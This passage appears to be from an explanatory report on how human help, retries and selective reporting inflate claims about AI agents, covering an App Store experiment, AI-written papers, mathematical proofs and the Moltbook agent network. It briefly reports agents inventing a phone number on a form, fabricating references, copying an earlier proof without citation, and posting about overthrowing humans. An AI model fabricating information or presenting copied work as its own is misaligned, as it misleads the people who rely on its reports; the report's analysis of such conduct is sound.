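Outsiders can download the app and read the full logs. The app works, but its sound switch does nothing and one of its App Store screenshots has obvious formatting errors, so Apple's approval is weak evidence of quality. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the experiment did not test how the agent would handle a rejection. It showed that an agent could get through a bureaucratic process with almost no help. The researchers warned Apple four weeks before publishing because spammers might do this thousands of times.

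### The second CRUX experiment

The second experiment, published in August 2026, gave agents a harder task. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the research questions from two AI papers that were not yet public and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days and $3,000 of model use to produce a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results from 1 to 6, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

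This time the rules also restricted the kind of help the researchers could give. They gave no advice specific to either question, and changed the harness only in ways that would suit machine-learning research in general. They list three interventions: repairing a bug in OpenClaw, adding 24 hours to the original 120-hour deadline, and asking the agents to rewrite papers that were almost impossible to follow. Elsewhere they mention providing credentials and setting up the project's files, which they presumably regarded as preparation.

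The extra day was generous but achieved little. Both agents had already submitted drafts and rated them a "weak reject" in their own reviews, with notes on what they would try next. One used the time for a nine-hour test of a new method, which failed. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The request for clearer writing gave the agents more information than the extra day did, because it identified a specific fault, but the graders still found the final papers dense and confusing.

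Human help makes a success weaker evidence that agents can work autonomously, but a failure despite help is stronger evidence that they can't. These agents fell short even with an extra day and advice on their writing, so they would probably have done so without that help. They did the engineering unaided, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented machines that kept crashing. Their failures were mostly errors of judgement, such as abandoning a promising idea after one small test.

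There are reasons to be cautious about the grades. The graders had answered the same questions in their own way, and they knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge in their summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, that the core team is known for a particular position on whether AI will soon improve itself explosively. The team recruited collaborators who disagreed with that position. It also repeated one of the two tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness, and got a similar result. The team plans further tests with newer models and more papers.

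### An entry in an intervention log

Readers can only weigh human help if somebody wrote down what it was. An intervention log should give the time of each intervention, what triggered it, exactly what the person did or said, and whether a better agent could have managed without it. It is also useful to note what the agent did next. A log entry for the avoidable intervention in the App Store experiment would look like this, based on the details Kapoor and colleagues published.

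| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | During Apple's ten-day review; no exact time in the published accounts |
| Trigger | The agent could not find the login details for the Apple developer account and asked for help |
| Content | A team member suggested reusing the details it already had and completing Apple's two-step login |
| What followed | The agent searched its memory, found a stored access key instead, and went back to checking the app's status without logging in |
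| Avoidable? | Yes, because the agent already had what it needed |

The missing time leaves the order of events unclear. Kapoor and colleagues write that the agent asked for credentials before it invented the phone number. But the help in this entry let the agent resume checks that began only after it had submitted the form with the invented number, which suggests the opposite order. The agent may have asked about credentials twice, since one of the unavoidable interventions was also a login. Exact times would show whether it stopped asking for help after an early request or had not yet learned to ask when it invented the number.

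The account of what the person said should stay as close to their actual words as possible, because "We helped with the login" could describe anything from giving a reminder to typing the password. Here the team member reminded the agent that it had the details but did not tell it where the key was, so the agent deserves most of the credit for recovering.

### Why a count of interventions misleads

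Comparing projects by the number of interventions reported makes teams that keep careful records look worse. The iPhone app had five reported interventions, while Cursor's browser and Carlini's compiler had none. But the researchers behind the app counted a restart and a security prompt, while Carlini's article presents his redesigned tests as lessons about working with agents, not as interventions.

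Counting human actions also gives each one the same weight. In GPT-4's TaskRabbit run, the researcher's one hint contributed more to the plan than all the manual clicks.

The difference is clearer when measured in bits, as "are you sure?" was earlier. If an agent asks a person to approve twenty security prompts, and "yes" is the only sensible answer each time, the approvals together carry close to zero bits. A person who tells the agent once which of 1,024 equally suspect files contains a bug gives it ten bits and saves it the entire search.

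An approval can matter even if it gives the agent no information, because the run may stop without it. Researchers can estimate an intervention's effect on success by giving it at random and comparing the outcomes. For example, if 35 of 50 runs succeed with a hint and 10 of 50 succeed without it, the hint raised the success rate from 20% to 70%. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) describes a method in which the harness records the agent's proposed action at each eligible point, then randomly either intervenes or doesn't, and the agent continues.

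The same test would rate a click on a compulsory security prompt even more highly, since no run could succeed without it. That rating would correctly reflect how much the agent depends on people but greatly overstate the skill they contributed. A log therefore needs to record what each intervention was and, where someone has measured it, its effect. The effect of a hint also depends on what help comes later, so a figure from a heavily supervised run may not apply to an agent left alone overnight.

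Random trials are practical for short tasks. Repeating the whole App Store experiment 100 times would cost about $100,000 at the original price and send 100 nearly identical apps to Apple's reviewers. Repeating only the steps before submission, building the app and filling in the forms, would cost around $2,500. Those trials could show how often the agent invents a phone number, but they would miss the lost credentials, because that problem arose while the agent was waiting for Apple.

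## AI-written papers and AI-assisted proofs

Repeating a task a hundred times can show how much a hint helps an agent, but it also gives the developer a hundred results to choose from. How misleading it is to publish only the best one depends on how many attempts there were and how often the agent succeeded.

### The arithmetic of retries

Suppose an agent succeeds in any one run with probability p, and the runs are independent. Each run fails with probability 1 − p, so k runs all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^k.

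An agent that succeeds 20% of the time has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of succeeding at least once in ten runs. An agent that succeeds only 3.4% of the time has about a 50% chance of doing so in twenty. For a customer who needs the agent to work every time, the relevant number is the chance that all k runs succeed, which is p^k, where p is the success rate for a single run.

| Success rate in one run | At least one success in ten runs | Ten successes in ten runs |
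|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 0.00001% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | over 99.99% | 35% |
| 99% | over 99.99% | 90% |

A developer who ran any of these four agents ten times could almost certainly publish a success, but the first two would disappoint customers.

The formula overestimates the benefit of retries when p is an average over tasks of unequal difficulty. In the graph-colouring experiment described earlier, 15 attempts would have raised GPT-4's score from 16% to 93% if every problem had been equally hard for it. The score rose only to about 40%, so some problems must have been so hard that extra attempts hardly helped.

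Anyone with the checking program from that experiment can pick out the correct colourings, at fifteen times the cost of a single attempt. If an expert has to choose the correct answer, a customer who runs the agent ten times without an expert has ten answers and no way to choose between them. The expert supplies the knowledge of which answer is right, as does an operator who asks "are you sure?" only after wrong answers.

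A checking program also has to be accurate. Suppose an agent writes a correct proof in 3.4% of runs, and a checker approves every correct proof but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 proofs, the checker will approve the 34 correct ones and about 48 wrong ones. Running the agent more often will produce more approved proofs, but most of them will still be wrong.

### The AI Scientist

The Tokyo company Sakana AI built The AI Scientist, an agent that comes up with machine-learning research ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. In 2025 Sakana's team submitted three of the agent's papers, with the organisers' permission, to a workshop on negative results at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might come from an AI system, but not which ones. They gave one of the three papers scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which was enough for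 acceptance, and the other two fell short. The team then withdrew the successful paper, as it had agreed beforehand. The workshop never published the paper, so the title of Sakana AI's announcement, *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), is slightly inaccurate.

People made several choices before submitting papers to the workshop. According to *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025), the agent first proposed about twenty ideas based on the workshop's theme. The team wanted something more applied, so it changed the agent's instructions and got about twenty more. The team then picked three of these roughly forty ideas, ran the agent several times on each, and read the manuscripts to choose the best one per idea. Nobody edited the code, the results or the text. *The AI Scientist-v2* doesn't report how many manuscripts the team chose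 from, so readers can't work out how often the agent wrote one worth submitting.

The team argues in its defence that choosing a paper is different from helping to write it. Yamada and colleagues compare themselves to a professor who decides which students' work is ready for review, and say they wanted to know whether the system could produce one acceptable paper, not how often. In their Nature paper, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) add that without filtering, the system would still have produced the same papers, along with others, at a higher total cost.

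This is right about who wrote the paper but less convincing as a description of the whole process, because the filtering required expertise. One of the criteria Lu and colleagues list was whether the code correctly implemented the idea. Somebody had to read the code to check this, and incorrect implementations were among the agent's common failures. A user who couldn't read the code would have had to submit everything and leave the filtering to the reviewers.

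One acceptance out of three is also weak evidence of the agent's success rate. The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions. If each paper had that chance, at least one of the three would be accepted 97% of the time, but even with a 20% chance each, at least one would be accepted 49% of the time. The team had already selected the three as the best of a larger number of manuscripts. If it had chosen from twenty, for example, an agent that wrote an acceptable paper in 3.4% of runs would have had an even chance of writing at least one.

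The reviewers were also an imperfect check. Sakana's team examined the accepted paper's code and found that about 57% of the data overlapped between the training and test sets, which could make the results unreliable. The reviewers didn't mention this in either of the two reviews that the team published. The team thought the accepted paper was good enough for the workshop, but that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

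Software could have made the selection instead. Lu and colleagues describe an Automated Reviewer that predicted conference decisions about as accurately as human reviewers by one overall measure. But on papers from 2025, it approved 52% of those the conference had rejected and turned down 17% of those the conference had accepted. If one in ten of the agent's manuscripts were acceptable, a manuscript approved by this program would have about a 15% chance of being acceptable, only slightly better than the 10% chance for one picked at random. The team's own reading probably improved the selection much more than this.

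The experiment did show that in early 2025 an agent could take a research project from an idea to a readable paper without human intervention in between.

### How other AI-written papers describe the human share

Choosing the task can matter as much as choosing the result. In *Closing the empirical loop*, Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues (2025) report that their agents autonomously designed three psychology studies, collected data online from 288 people and wrote up the findings. Computing cost about $114 per study, and the participants received about $4,500 in total. But the researchers had chosen a field they knew well and supplied three established tests, of visual memory, mental rotation and the vividness of mental images. The agents therefore did not have to find tests that measure what they should, which is a difficult part of experimental psychology. The other two studies also reused the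 data from the first. The agents evidently did most of the remaining work, though several of the researchers work for the company that owns the system.

*The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a similar project, in which another team used an AI system that automates parts of research to produce a paper accepted by the ALIFE 2026 conference. The team had checked and edited the manuscript thoroughly, so it took credit and responsibility for the paper and called the system a tool.

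Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, required each paper to have an AI model as its first author and used AI models for the first round of reviewing. It also asked each paper's human co-authors to report AI's share of the work at four stages: forming the hypothesis, designing and running the experiment, analysing the results, and writing. For each stage, they chose one of four categories, from at least 95% human to at least 95% AI (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*).

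AI reportedly did at least 95% of the work at every stage in 23.3% of the 253 complete submissions, but in only 14.9% of the 48 accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues take this as a sign that better papers tended to have more human involvement. The percentages correspond to about 59 submissions and seven acceptances, an acceptance rate of 12%, compared with about 21% for the other submissions. With so few papers, chance could explain the gap. The share of papers in which AI did at least half the work at every stage was also almost the same among submissions (56.7%) and accepted papers (55.3%).

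The reports suggest that people contributed more to the early stages and left more of the analysis and writing to AI. They are rough estimates, because it is hard to say what 95% of a hypothesis would be, and authors who wanted to enter a conference for AI-led research had a reason to overstate the AI's share. Still, an independent automated search flagged at least one possibly invented reference in more than half of the submissions, so many human co-authors can't have checked the text very closely.

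### Tao's olympiad team

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students, by solving five of the six problems. That month the mathematician Terence Tao explained in posts on Mastodon why such results are hard to compare with the students' or with each other.

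Under the normal rules, contestants work alone with pen and paper and have four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems. Their team leader can't help them. Tao imagined a leader who changes these conditions one at a time. The students get several days for each problem. The leader rewrites the questions in a more convenient form, or lets the students use computers and textbooks. They work on the same problem together, while the leader suggests promising approaches and steers them away from dead ends. All six write a solution, but the leader submits only the best. If none is good enough, the leader withdraws the team, and nobody learns that it took part.

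The students still write every solution, but Tao argued that a team that might not reliably win bronze medals under the normal rules could reliably win gold under some of these. For example, if each of six students has an independent 20% chance of solving a problem, and the leader can recognise a correct solution, the team will submit one 74% of the time. If the team also withdraws whenever it has no correct solution, its public record will show no failures.

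Later work with AI models supports the general point. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) mentions an experiment in which three publicly available models reached gold-medal standard on the same olympiad with a hand-built harness that had a model write solutions and then check them. The gold-medal version of DeepMind's own model had failed the sixth problem. The paper reports that a newer version could solve it with an extreme amount of computation, though the problem had been public for six months by then.

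Using more computation is fair, and a limit of four and a half hours has no obvious equivalent for a machine that can try many approaches at once. A model's ability to choose its own best answer is also part of what it can do. Tao's objection applies most clearly to hints and choices made by people, and to companies that announce a score without the conditions. A claim about what AI can do is too vague to test without such conditions. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), an essay about the effects of AI on the field, includes several of them when it predicts what AI tools will soon be able to do at some expense, with some level of human supervision and with some success rate.

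Mathematicians who try an agent on hundreds of open problems and announce only the ones it solves hide how often it fails. Feng and colleagues reported the failures too when they tested Aletheia, DeepMind's agent for mathematical research. In December 2025 they ran it on 700 problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. Aletheia returned 212 answers that it marked as potentially correct, and the team was able to judge 200 of them. Of these, 137 were fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were correct only under a reading of the problem that Erdős clearly hadn't intended, which often made it trivial. The remaining 13 solved the intended problem, but nine of those solutions were already in the literature. Aletheia had therefore found apparently new solutions to four of the 700 problems.

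A press release about only those four solutions would have been accurate, but readers would have learned little about how Aletheia usually performs on open problems. The experts also judged none of the four substantial enough for a research paper by itself. These figures are for a model from November 2025, and Feng and colleagues found the next version, from January 2026, much stronger. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) takes the same idea further by testing models on a random sample of published conjectures.

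### First Proof

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). They wanted to find out how well AI systems could answer such questions "without an expert in the loop". They had already proved the answers but had not put the proofs online, so an AI system could not look them up. The public had about a week to try the questions and was asked to share complete transcripts, but there were no binding rules. In their own tests, the mathematicians gave each model one attempt per question and did not follow up, although they expected some back and forth to produce better answers. A publicly available model solved two of the ten questions under these conditions.

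OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten. The company first thought that six of the proofs were probably correct, then found that one of them was wrong. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes the process as having "limited human supervision", but the researchers did more than that phrase suggests. They sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising earlier. They asked it to expand or clarify some proofs after experts had commented, and passed material back and forth between it and ChatGPT. For some problems, they chose the best of a few attempts themselves. The model was also still in training, so they were using a stronger version by the end of the week than at the start.

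OpenAI acknowledged that this was not a properly controlled evaluation. It later added an appendix with examples that simulate the researchers' prompts, which is less useful than the actual transcripts would be. Anthropic (2026), one of OpenAI's main competitors, reasonably commented in a research round-up that the details of how the problems were solved matter a lot.

DeepMind's team intervened much less. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* that they pasted in the ten problems exactly as published, then passed Aletheia's answers through a second prompt they had written in advance. They did not ask for clarification when they failed to understand a step. They emailed the results to the organisers 52 minutes before the official solutions came out.

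They did this twice, with two versions of the underlying model. The first version solved four problems and the second solved five, although two of the seven experts who examined one of those five proofs thought it incomplete. Taking the better answer to each problem gives the published score of six. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they used their own expertise to choose the preferred answers, and write that letting experts choose among many attempts offers "a potentially huge performance advantage" unrelated to what the AI can do. Here, choosing added one or two problems to the score. A mathematician who ran one version once and could not judge the answers would have had four or five correct proofs and at least one bad one.

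OpenAI's five and DeepMind's six therefore measure different things. The published prompts and outputs show that Aletheia did all the mathematics in its solutions. OpenAI's model may well have done nearly all of it too, since asking for a clearer proof doesn't supply one, but a suggestion to retry a promising strategy can provide real mathematical guidance. OpenAI's model solved two problems for which neither version of Aletheia offered an answer. It may have been the stronger model on those problems, or the suggestions may have enabled it to solve them.

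The organisers ran the next round themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, explain that this was the only way to be certain about the prompts and human involvement. They tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses built by university teams on ten new problems. Each system had 24 hours and no further contact with people. About 30 mathematicians graded the answers, which were labelled with animal names to hide which system had written them. Abouzaid and colleagues describe the systems' autonomy as "not verified" in the first round and "near-guaranteed" in the second.

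Between them, the four systems produced passing solutions to seven of the ten problems, so no single system solved more than seven. One of the solutions used a new approach that impressed the graders. Several other leading models had failed on all ten problems in preliminary tests, so the selection of problems probably worked against the AI systems. These results are strong evidence that AI systems of mid-2026 could prove some research-level results without help.

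Even these runs contained an unacknowledged human contribution. Three systems solved one problem by adapting the proof of a similar result that the problem's author had published earlier. Several of the solutions closely followed the earlier paper's wording and labels without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues note that graders would have flagged a human author for plagiarism.

### Credit for a proof that is certainly correct

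If a computer has checked every step of a proof, the theorem is true whether a person, a model or both found the proof, and however many attempts failed first. Hidden human help can still mislead people about who deserves the credit, and therefore about what to expect from the model on the next problem.

The most famous example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that all 175,187 files passed his checks the next day. A second, independently written checking program also found no errors. Software can't check whether the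 formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, so Rubinstein also set out the theorems and explained why it does. He ran the checks with the help of Claude Code, but this doesn't weaken them, because the checking programs accept or reject each step by fixed rules.

Alpöge described the work as a collaboration with Claude that he led at first. He had prepared for this problem since his student days. By his account, he set them on a path that combined two very different ideas from a simpler setting, then guided them to the corresponding situation in the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His example is a step in which the proof has to apply a construction called a theta lift many times. Claude suggested making the chain of lifts about as long as the square root of the length of the sum they were studying, which Alpöge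 expected to astonish other mathematicians.

Claude clearly did most of the work by volume, since a person who wrote 1,000 lines of Lean a day would need more than 46 years to write 17 million. Claude also seems to have supplied many of the decisive ideas in the later stages. But Alpöge chose the direction, and few people could have done so. The proof is therefore very strong evidence of what an expert and a model can do together. It does not show that Claude would have found the proof if given only the conjecture, pasted in as DeepMind's team did with the First Proof problems.

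Three days later, the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees and claimed a much smaller share of the work for themselves. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Since the 1990s, researchers had known a method that finds one in time proportional to the size of the network, but it relied on random choices. The best method without randomness was very slightly slower. The new algorithm matches the speed of the random method without using randomness. In a passage that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quoted on his blog, the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They had verified, simplified and clarified the result.

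On this account, the model did most of the work, including the part researchers usually get credit for. The account is credible because scientists rarely give away credit for solving a decades-old problem, but this reason is weaker than it used to be. Feng and colleagues point out that mathematicians now have an incentive to overstate AI's contribution, because it brings them far more publicity. Words such as "minimal" and "limited" are also hard to compare. OpenAI used "limited human supervision" for a process that included expert feedback and suggested strategies, while Khanna, Putterman and Song may have meant much less human involvement.

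### Autonomy levels and interaction cards

Feng and colleagues proposed a more precise vocabulary, modelled on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. It rates the AI's autonomy and the result's mathematical significance separately. At Level H, people produced the core of the mathematics and the AI did minor jobs, such as searching the literature or writing routine proofs. At Level C, both contributed something essential. At Level A, the AI produced the core without essential human intervention, although people may have posed the question and written the final paper. Significance runs from 0 (negligible novelty) through 2 (publishable in a research journal) to 4 (a landmark breakthrough).

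Rating autonomy and significance separately prevents the common mistake of assuming that a result is important because an AI produced it autonomously. DeepMind's team rated three of Aletheia's Erdős solutions A0, meaning fully autonomous but of negligible novelty. It gave A2 to a paper on quantities called eigenweights, for which Aletheia had produced all the mathematics. Another paper got C2 because Aletheia had suggested the overall strategy and two mathematicians had worked out the proof, a reversal of the usual roles. In February 2026 the team had no results at significance levels 3 or 4.

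The proposal's second part is the human–AI interaction card, a short list of who did what, in order, with a link to the raw prompts and outputs. The card for the eigenweights paper has three rounds. In each, a person asks about one family of cases and Aletheia returns a fully correct solution. A card for the Riemann hypothesis, based on Alpöge's account and the published checks, might look like this.

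| Who | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Alpöge | Chose the problem and set the direction, combining two ideas from a simpler setting |
| Unclear | Found the newer of those two ideas |
| Alpöge | Guided the work to the corresponding situation in the full problem |
| Claude | Supplied many later steps, including the length of the chain of theta lifts |
| Alpöge and Claude | Turned the argument into 17 million lines of Lean, nearly all of which Claude must have written |
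| Rubinstein and others | Ran independent computer checks, which found no errors |

By DeepMind's definitions this is a C4, a landmark result to which both the human and the AI contributed something essential. The spanning tree algorithm would get an A for autonomy if it was produced as described. The lower autonomy rating is not a criticism of Claude, since this problem was much harder than the Erdős problems that Aletheia solved alone. The second row shows a limit of accounts written from memory. Alpöge described the newer idea as already surprising but didn't say whether he or Claude thought of it, and only the raw prompts and outputs could settle that.

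The cards describe only the successful attempt. Aletheia's card for First Proof lists two prompts and two responses, but it doesn't mention that the team ran the whole process twice and that experts then chose the better answers. Feng and colleagues disclose this elsewhere in the paper. The eigenweights paper likewise came from a wider trial in which Aletheia made no progress on most of the problems. Two more lines on each card, giving the number of attempts and who chose between them, would let readers account for retries themselves.

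## Moltbook, a social network for AI agents

Someone can fill in an interaction card only if they know what people contributed and are willing to write it down. Moltbook had tens of thousands of active accounts in early 2026, and an account's owner might have written a given post, suggested its topic or known nothing about it. The site didn't record which, so researchers had to infer the human share from outside. The best-known attempt relied on when accounts posted.

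### A religion and threats against humanity

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook in late January 2026. Like the discussion site Reddit, it has posts, comments, votes and topic-based communities, but only AI agents are supposed to post, while people watch. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, the same harness used in the App Store experiment.

Within days, agents appeared to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism, with five tenets and a scripture, the Book of Molt. Others posted about overthrowing humans, debated whether they were conscious or discussed a secret language. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Elon Musk said the site marked the "very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI might surpass human intelligence. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called it the most incredible "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent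 thing" he had recently seen, but later a "dumpster fire".

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, was not surprised by the posts. He told Huamani that models have learned from Reddit and from science fiction about AI, so an agent told to post on Moltbook will write something that resembles both. If he is right, agents could have written the manifestos without a human script, but the manifestos would still be poor evidence that agents had turned against people.

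### What the database revealed

The security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could access Moltbook's database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the site claimed 1.5 million agents, but the database listed only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots", which Fortune (2026) repeated.

The 88-to-1 ratio is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it looks, and mostly shows how easy it was to register agents that did nothing. Gal Nagli, the Wiz researcher who examined the site, told Huamani that he had directed his own agent to register a million accounts. If the 1.5 million included those, the other owners had about 29 agents each. Most registered accounts never posted. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) examined about 107,000 X accounts that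 owners had linked to their agents, and nearly every one controlled a single agent. A person can open several X accounts, so this doesn't rule out one person running many agents.

More importantly for judging the posts, Wiz also found that Moltbook had no way to check that an "agent" was an AI, and a person could post as one by sending the site a simple web request. The open database also let outsiders take over any account and rewrite existing posts, which Wiz tested by editing one. Moltbook closed the database about three hours after Wiz first contacted it. Keeping people from posting through the ordinary route was harder. *When Agents Talk*, a 2026 report by the security firm 10a Labs, says that agents had to solve a CAPTCHA before posting, but that people could get past it by hand or with a language model.

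People could therefore have written any of the posts, but that doesn't show how many they wrote. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, found that several viral screenshots came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site. MIT Technology Review, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *On Moltbook*, reported that people posing as bots had written many of the viral comments.

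### Li's timing method

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure human influence across the whole site, using 226,938 posts from its first two weeks. The method depends on OpenClaw's "heartbeat", a timer that wakes an agent at set intervals. Moltbook's instructions told agents to check the site every four hours or more. At each check, the agent reads the feed and decides whether to post. An owner can also tell an agent to post at any time. Li reasoned that unattended agents would post at regular intervals and that human prompting would make the timing irregular.

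Li measured how regularly each account posted by using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between consecutive posts divided by their mean. Because the score is relative to the average gap, an account that posts hourly and one that posts daily can get the same score. Li left out comments, because agents often comment in reaction to others, and excluded accounts with fewer than five posts.

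Suppose one account posts with gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours. The mean is 4 hours. The gaps differ from it by 1, 0, 0 and 1 hours, so the average squared difference is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.71 hours. The coefficient of variation is 0.71 / 4, or 0.18. A second account posts with gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours. Its mean is also 4 hours, but its standard deviation is about 5.8 hours, which gives a coefficient of 1.44. Li's method would classify the first account as autonomous and the second as human-influenced.

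| Coefficient of variation | Li's interpretation | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Autonomous, very regular | 584 | 5.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Autonomous, regular | 926 | 9.4% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | Human-influenced, irregular | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| Above 2.0 | Human-influenced, very irregular | 1,665 | 16.9% |

Of the 9,838 accounts with enough posts to classify, 15.3% looked autonomous and 54.8% looked human-influenced. Another 46,094 accounts, or 82% of those that posted, had too few posts to classify.

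### How an unattended agent can look irregular

The heartbeat determines when an agent checks the site, but the agent doesn't have to post at every check. Suppose an agent checks exactly every four hours and posts at a quarter of its checks, at random. If p is the chance of posting at any one check, the coefficient of variation of the gaps between posts is √(1 − p), or 0.87 for this agent. Under Li's method it would be classified as unclear, even though no human has intervened. To score below 0.5, such an agent has to post at more than three quarters of its checks. The method therefore identifies agents that post at almost every check, and may miss more selective ones.

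The schedule also changed during the two weeks that Li studied. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of Moltbook's instructions and found that the interval between checks fell from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February. An agent that posted at every check for five days before the change and five days after it would have 30 gaps of four hours and 240 gaps of half an hour. Its coefficient of variation would be 1.24, so Li would count it as human-influenced even though it followed the schedule exactly.

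Fully automated accounts can be even more erratic. Of the 100 most active accounts still running near the end of Zerhoudi and colleagues' 40-day study, 99 had irregular timing. The busiest made 58,995 posts and comments, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, so no person was typing them. These figures include comments, which Li left out, but they show that software can produce bursts followed by silence. A person may still have written that software and decided what it would post.

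Regular timing doesn't rule out human influence either. An owner can schedule an advertisement every four hours, and the account will look autonomous.

Li looked for other signs of human influence that might confirm the timing results, such as promotional language in posts and throwaway X accounts among the owners. Neither was significantly associated with timing. Li interprets this as evidence that the signals measure different kinds of human influence. That is possible, but the same result would occur if timing were a poor measure. Li had no accounts whose owners' behaviour was known, so couldn't tell which explanation was right.

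The study's evidence on one group of accounts is much stronger. Four accounts wrote about a third of all the comments Li had collected by 5 February, nearly all of them on that day. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Independent agents would be very unlikely to comment this close together so often by chance. The four accounts' comments were quite varied, so they may have had several operators, but somebody was almost certainly coordinating them.

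### The 44-hour shutdown

Li relied mainly on a shutdown to validate the method. After the security breach, Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and cancelled every agent's login credentials, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% "overall". Li concluded that human-operated agents had returned first and that the timing measure was therefore valid.

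The 36.9% doesn't match the 54.8% that the same paper gives for all classifiable accounts. Li mentions that a preliminary analysis of a shorter period found less human influence, so the lower figure is probably left over from that analysis. Using 54.8% reduces the difference from 51 percentage points to 33, which is still large.

More seriously, the shutdown itself makes accounts look irregular. For example, an agent might post exactly every four hours and have 30 gaps between posts, one of them the 44-hour outage. Its mean gap would be 5.3 hours, with a standard deviation of 7.2 hours and a coefficient of 1.35, well above Li's threshold for human influence. Even over two weeks, including the outage, its coefficient would stay above 1.0. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second but doesn't mention removing the outage. If the outage stayed in the data, nearly every account that posted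 both before the shutdown and soon after it would look human-influenced, even one run entirely by a timer.

This would also explain an apparent contradiction in the paper. Li reports that 47.9% of accounts looked autonomous between 3 and 6 February, just after the restart, and attributes this to agents running on a heartbeat resuming before people re-engaged. Elsewhere, Li says that human-operated agents returned first. A calculation covering only the days after the restart contains no outage, so accounts that post at regular intervals would look regular again.

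Even a corrected version of the test would be hard to interpret. Every agent needed its owner to reconnect it, so the agents that returned first were those with the most attentive owners. But an owner who reconnects an agent within an hour may never tell it what to write.

The dates of the outage are also inconsistent. Li says it lasted from 17:35 on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, which is about 68 hours. If it started on 1 February, a date that appears elsewhere in the paper, it lasted about 44 hours. Li wrote the paper in under three weeks, with a lot of help from AI tools, and warns that it may contain errors.

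### Tracing six viral topics

Li also searched for the first post on each of six topics that had attracted attention, then checked when the account behind it posted and how common the topic was before and after the shutdown.

| Topic | Timing of the first account | Fall in the topic's share of content | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably human |
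| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Hostility to humans | Unclear (0.88) | 7.2-fold | Probably human |
| "My human" | Not classifiable | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret languages | Not classifiable | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

Li found that none of the six topics began with a clearly autonomous account. But only four of the first accounts could be classified, and only about 15% of all classifiable accounts looked autonomous. Among four classifiable accounts picked at random, the chance that none would look autonomous is 0.847⁴, or about 51%, and the chance that at least three would look irregular is about 39%. The result is therefore roughly what we would expect even if human influence were unrelated to which topics went viral.

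The conclusion about hostility to humans rests entirely on the topic's decline, because the first account's timing was unclear. Li argues that the topic faded because people had stopped promoting it. Posts about "my human" also fell sharply, but Li attributes that drop to a disruption to Moltbook's own suggestions, which included "share something you helped your human with today". Either cause could explain a decline, or agents and owners might have moved on to a new subject.

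The search may also have missed the true origin of each topic, because it looked for keywords, including "awareness" and "existence". The supposed first post on consciousness discussed error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, and may have had no connection to the posts that later spread. Li finds the post's sophistication more consistent with careful human writing, but a language model could easily have written it.

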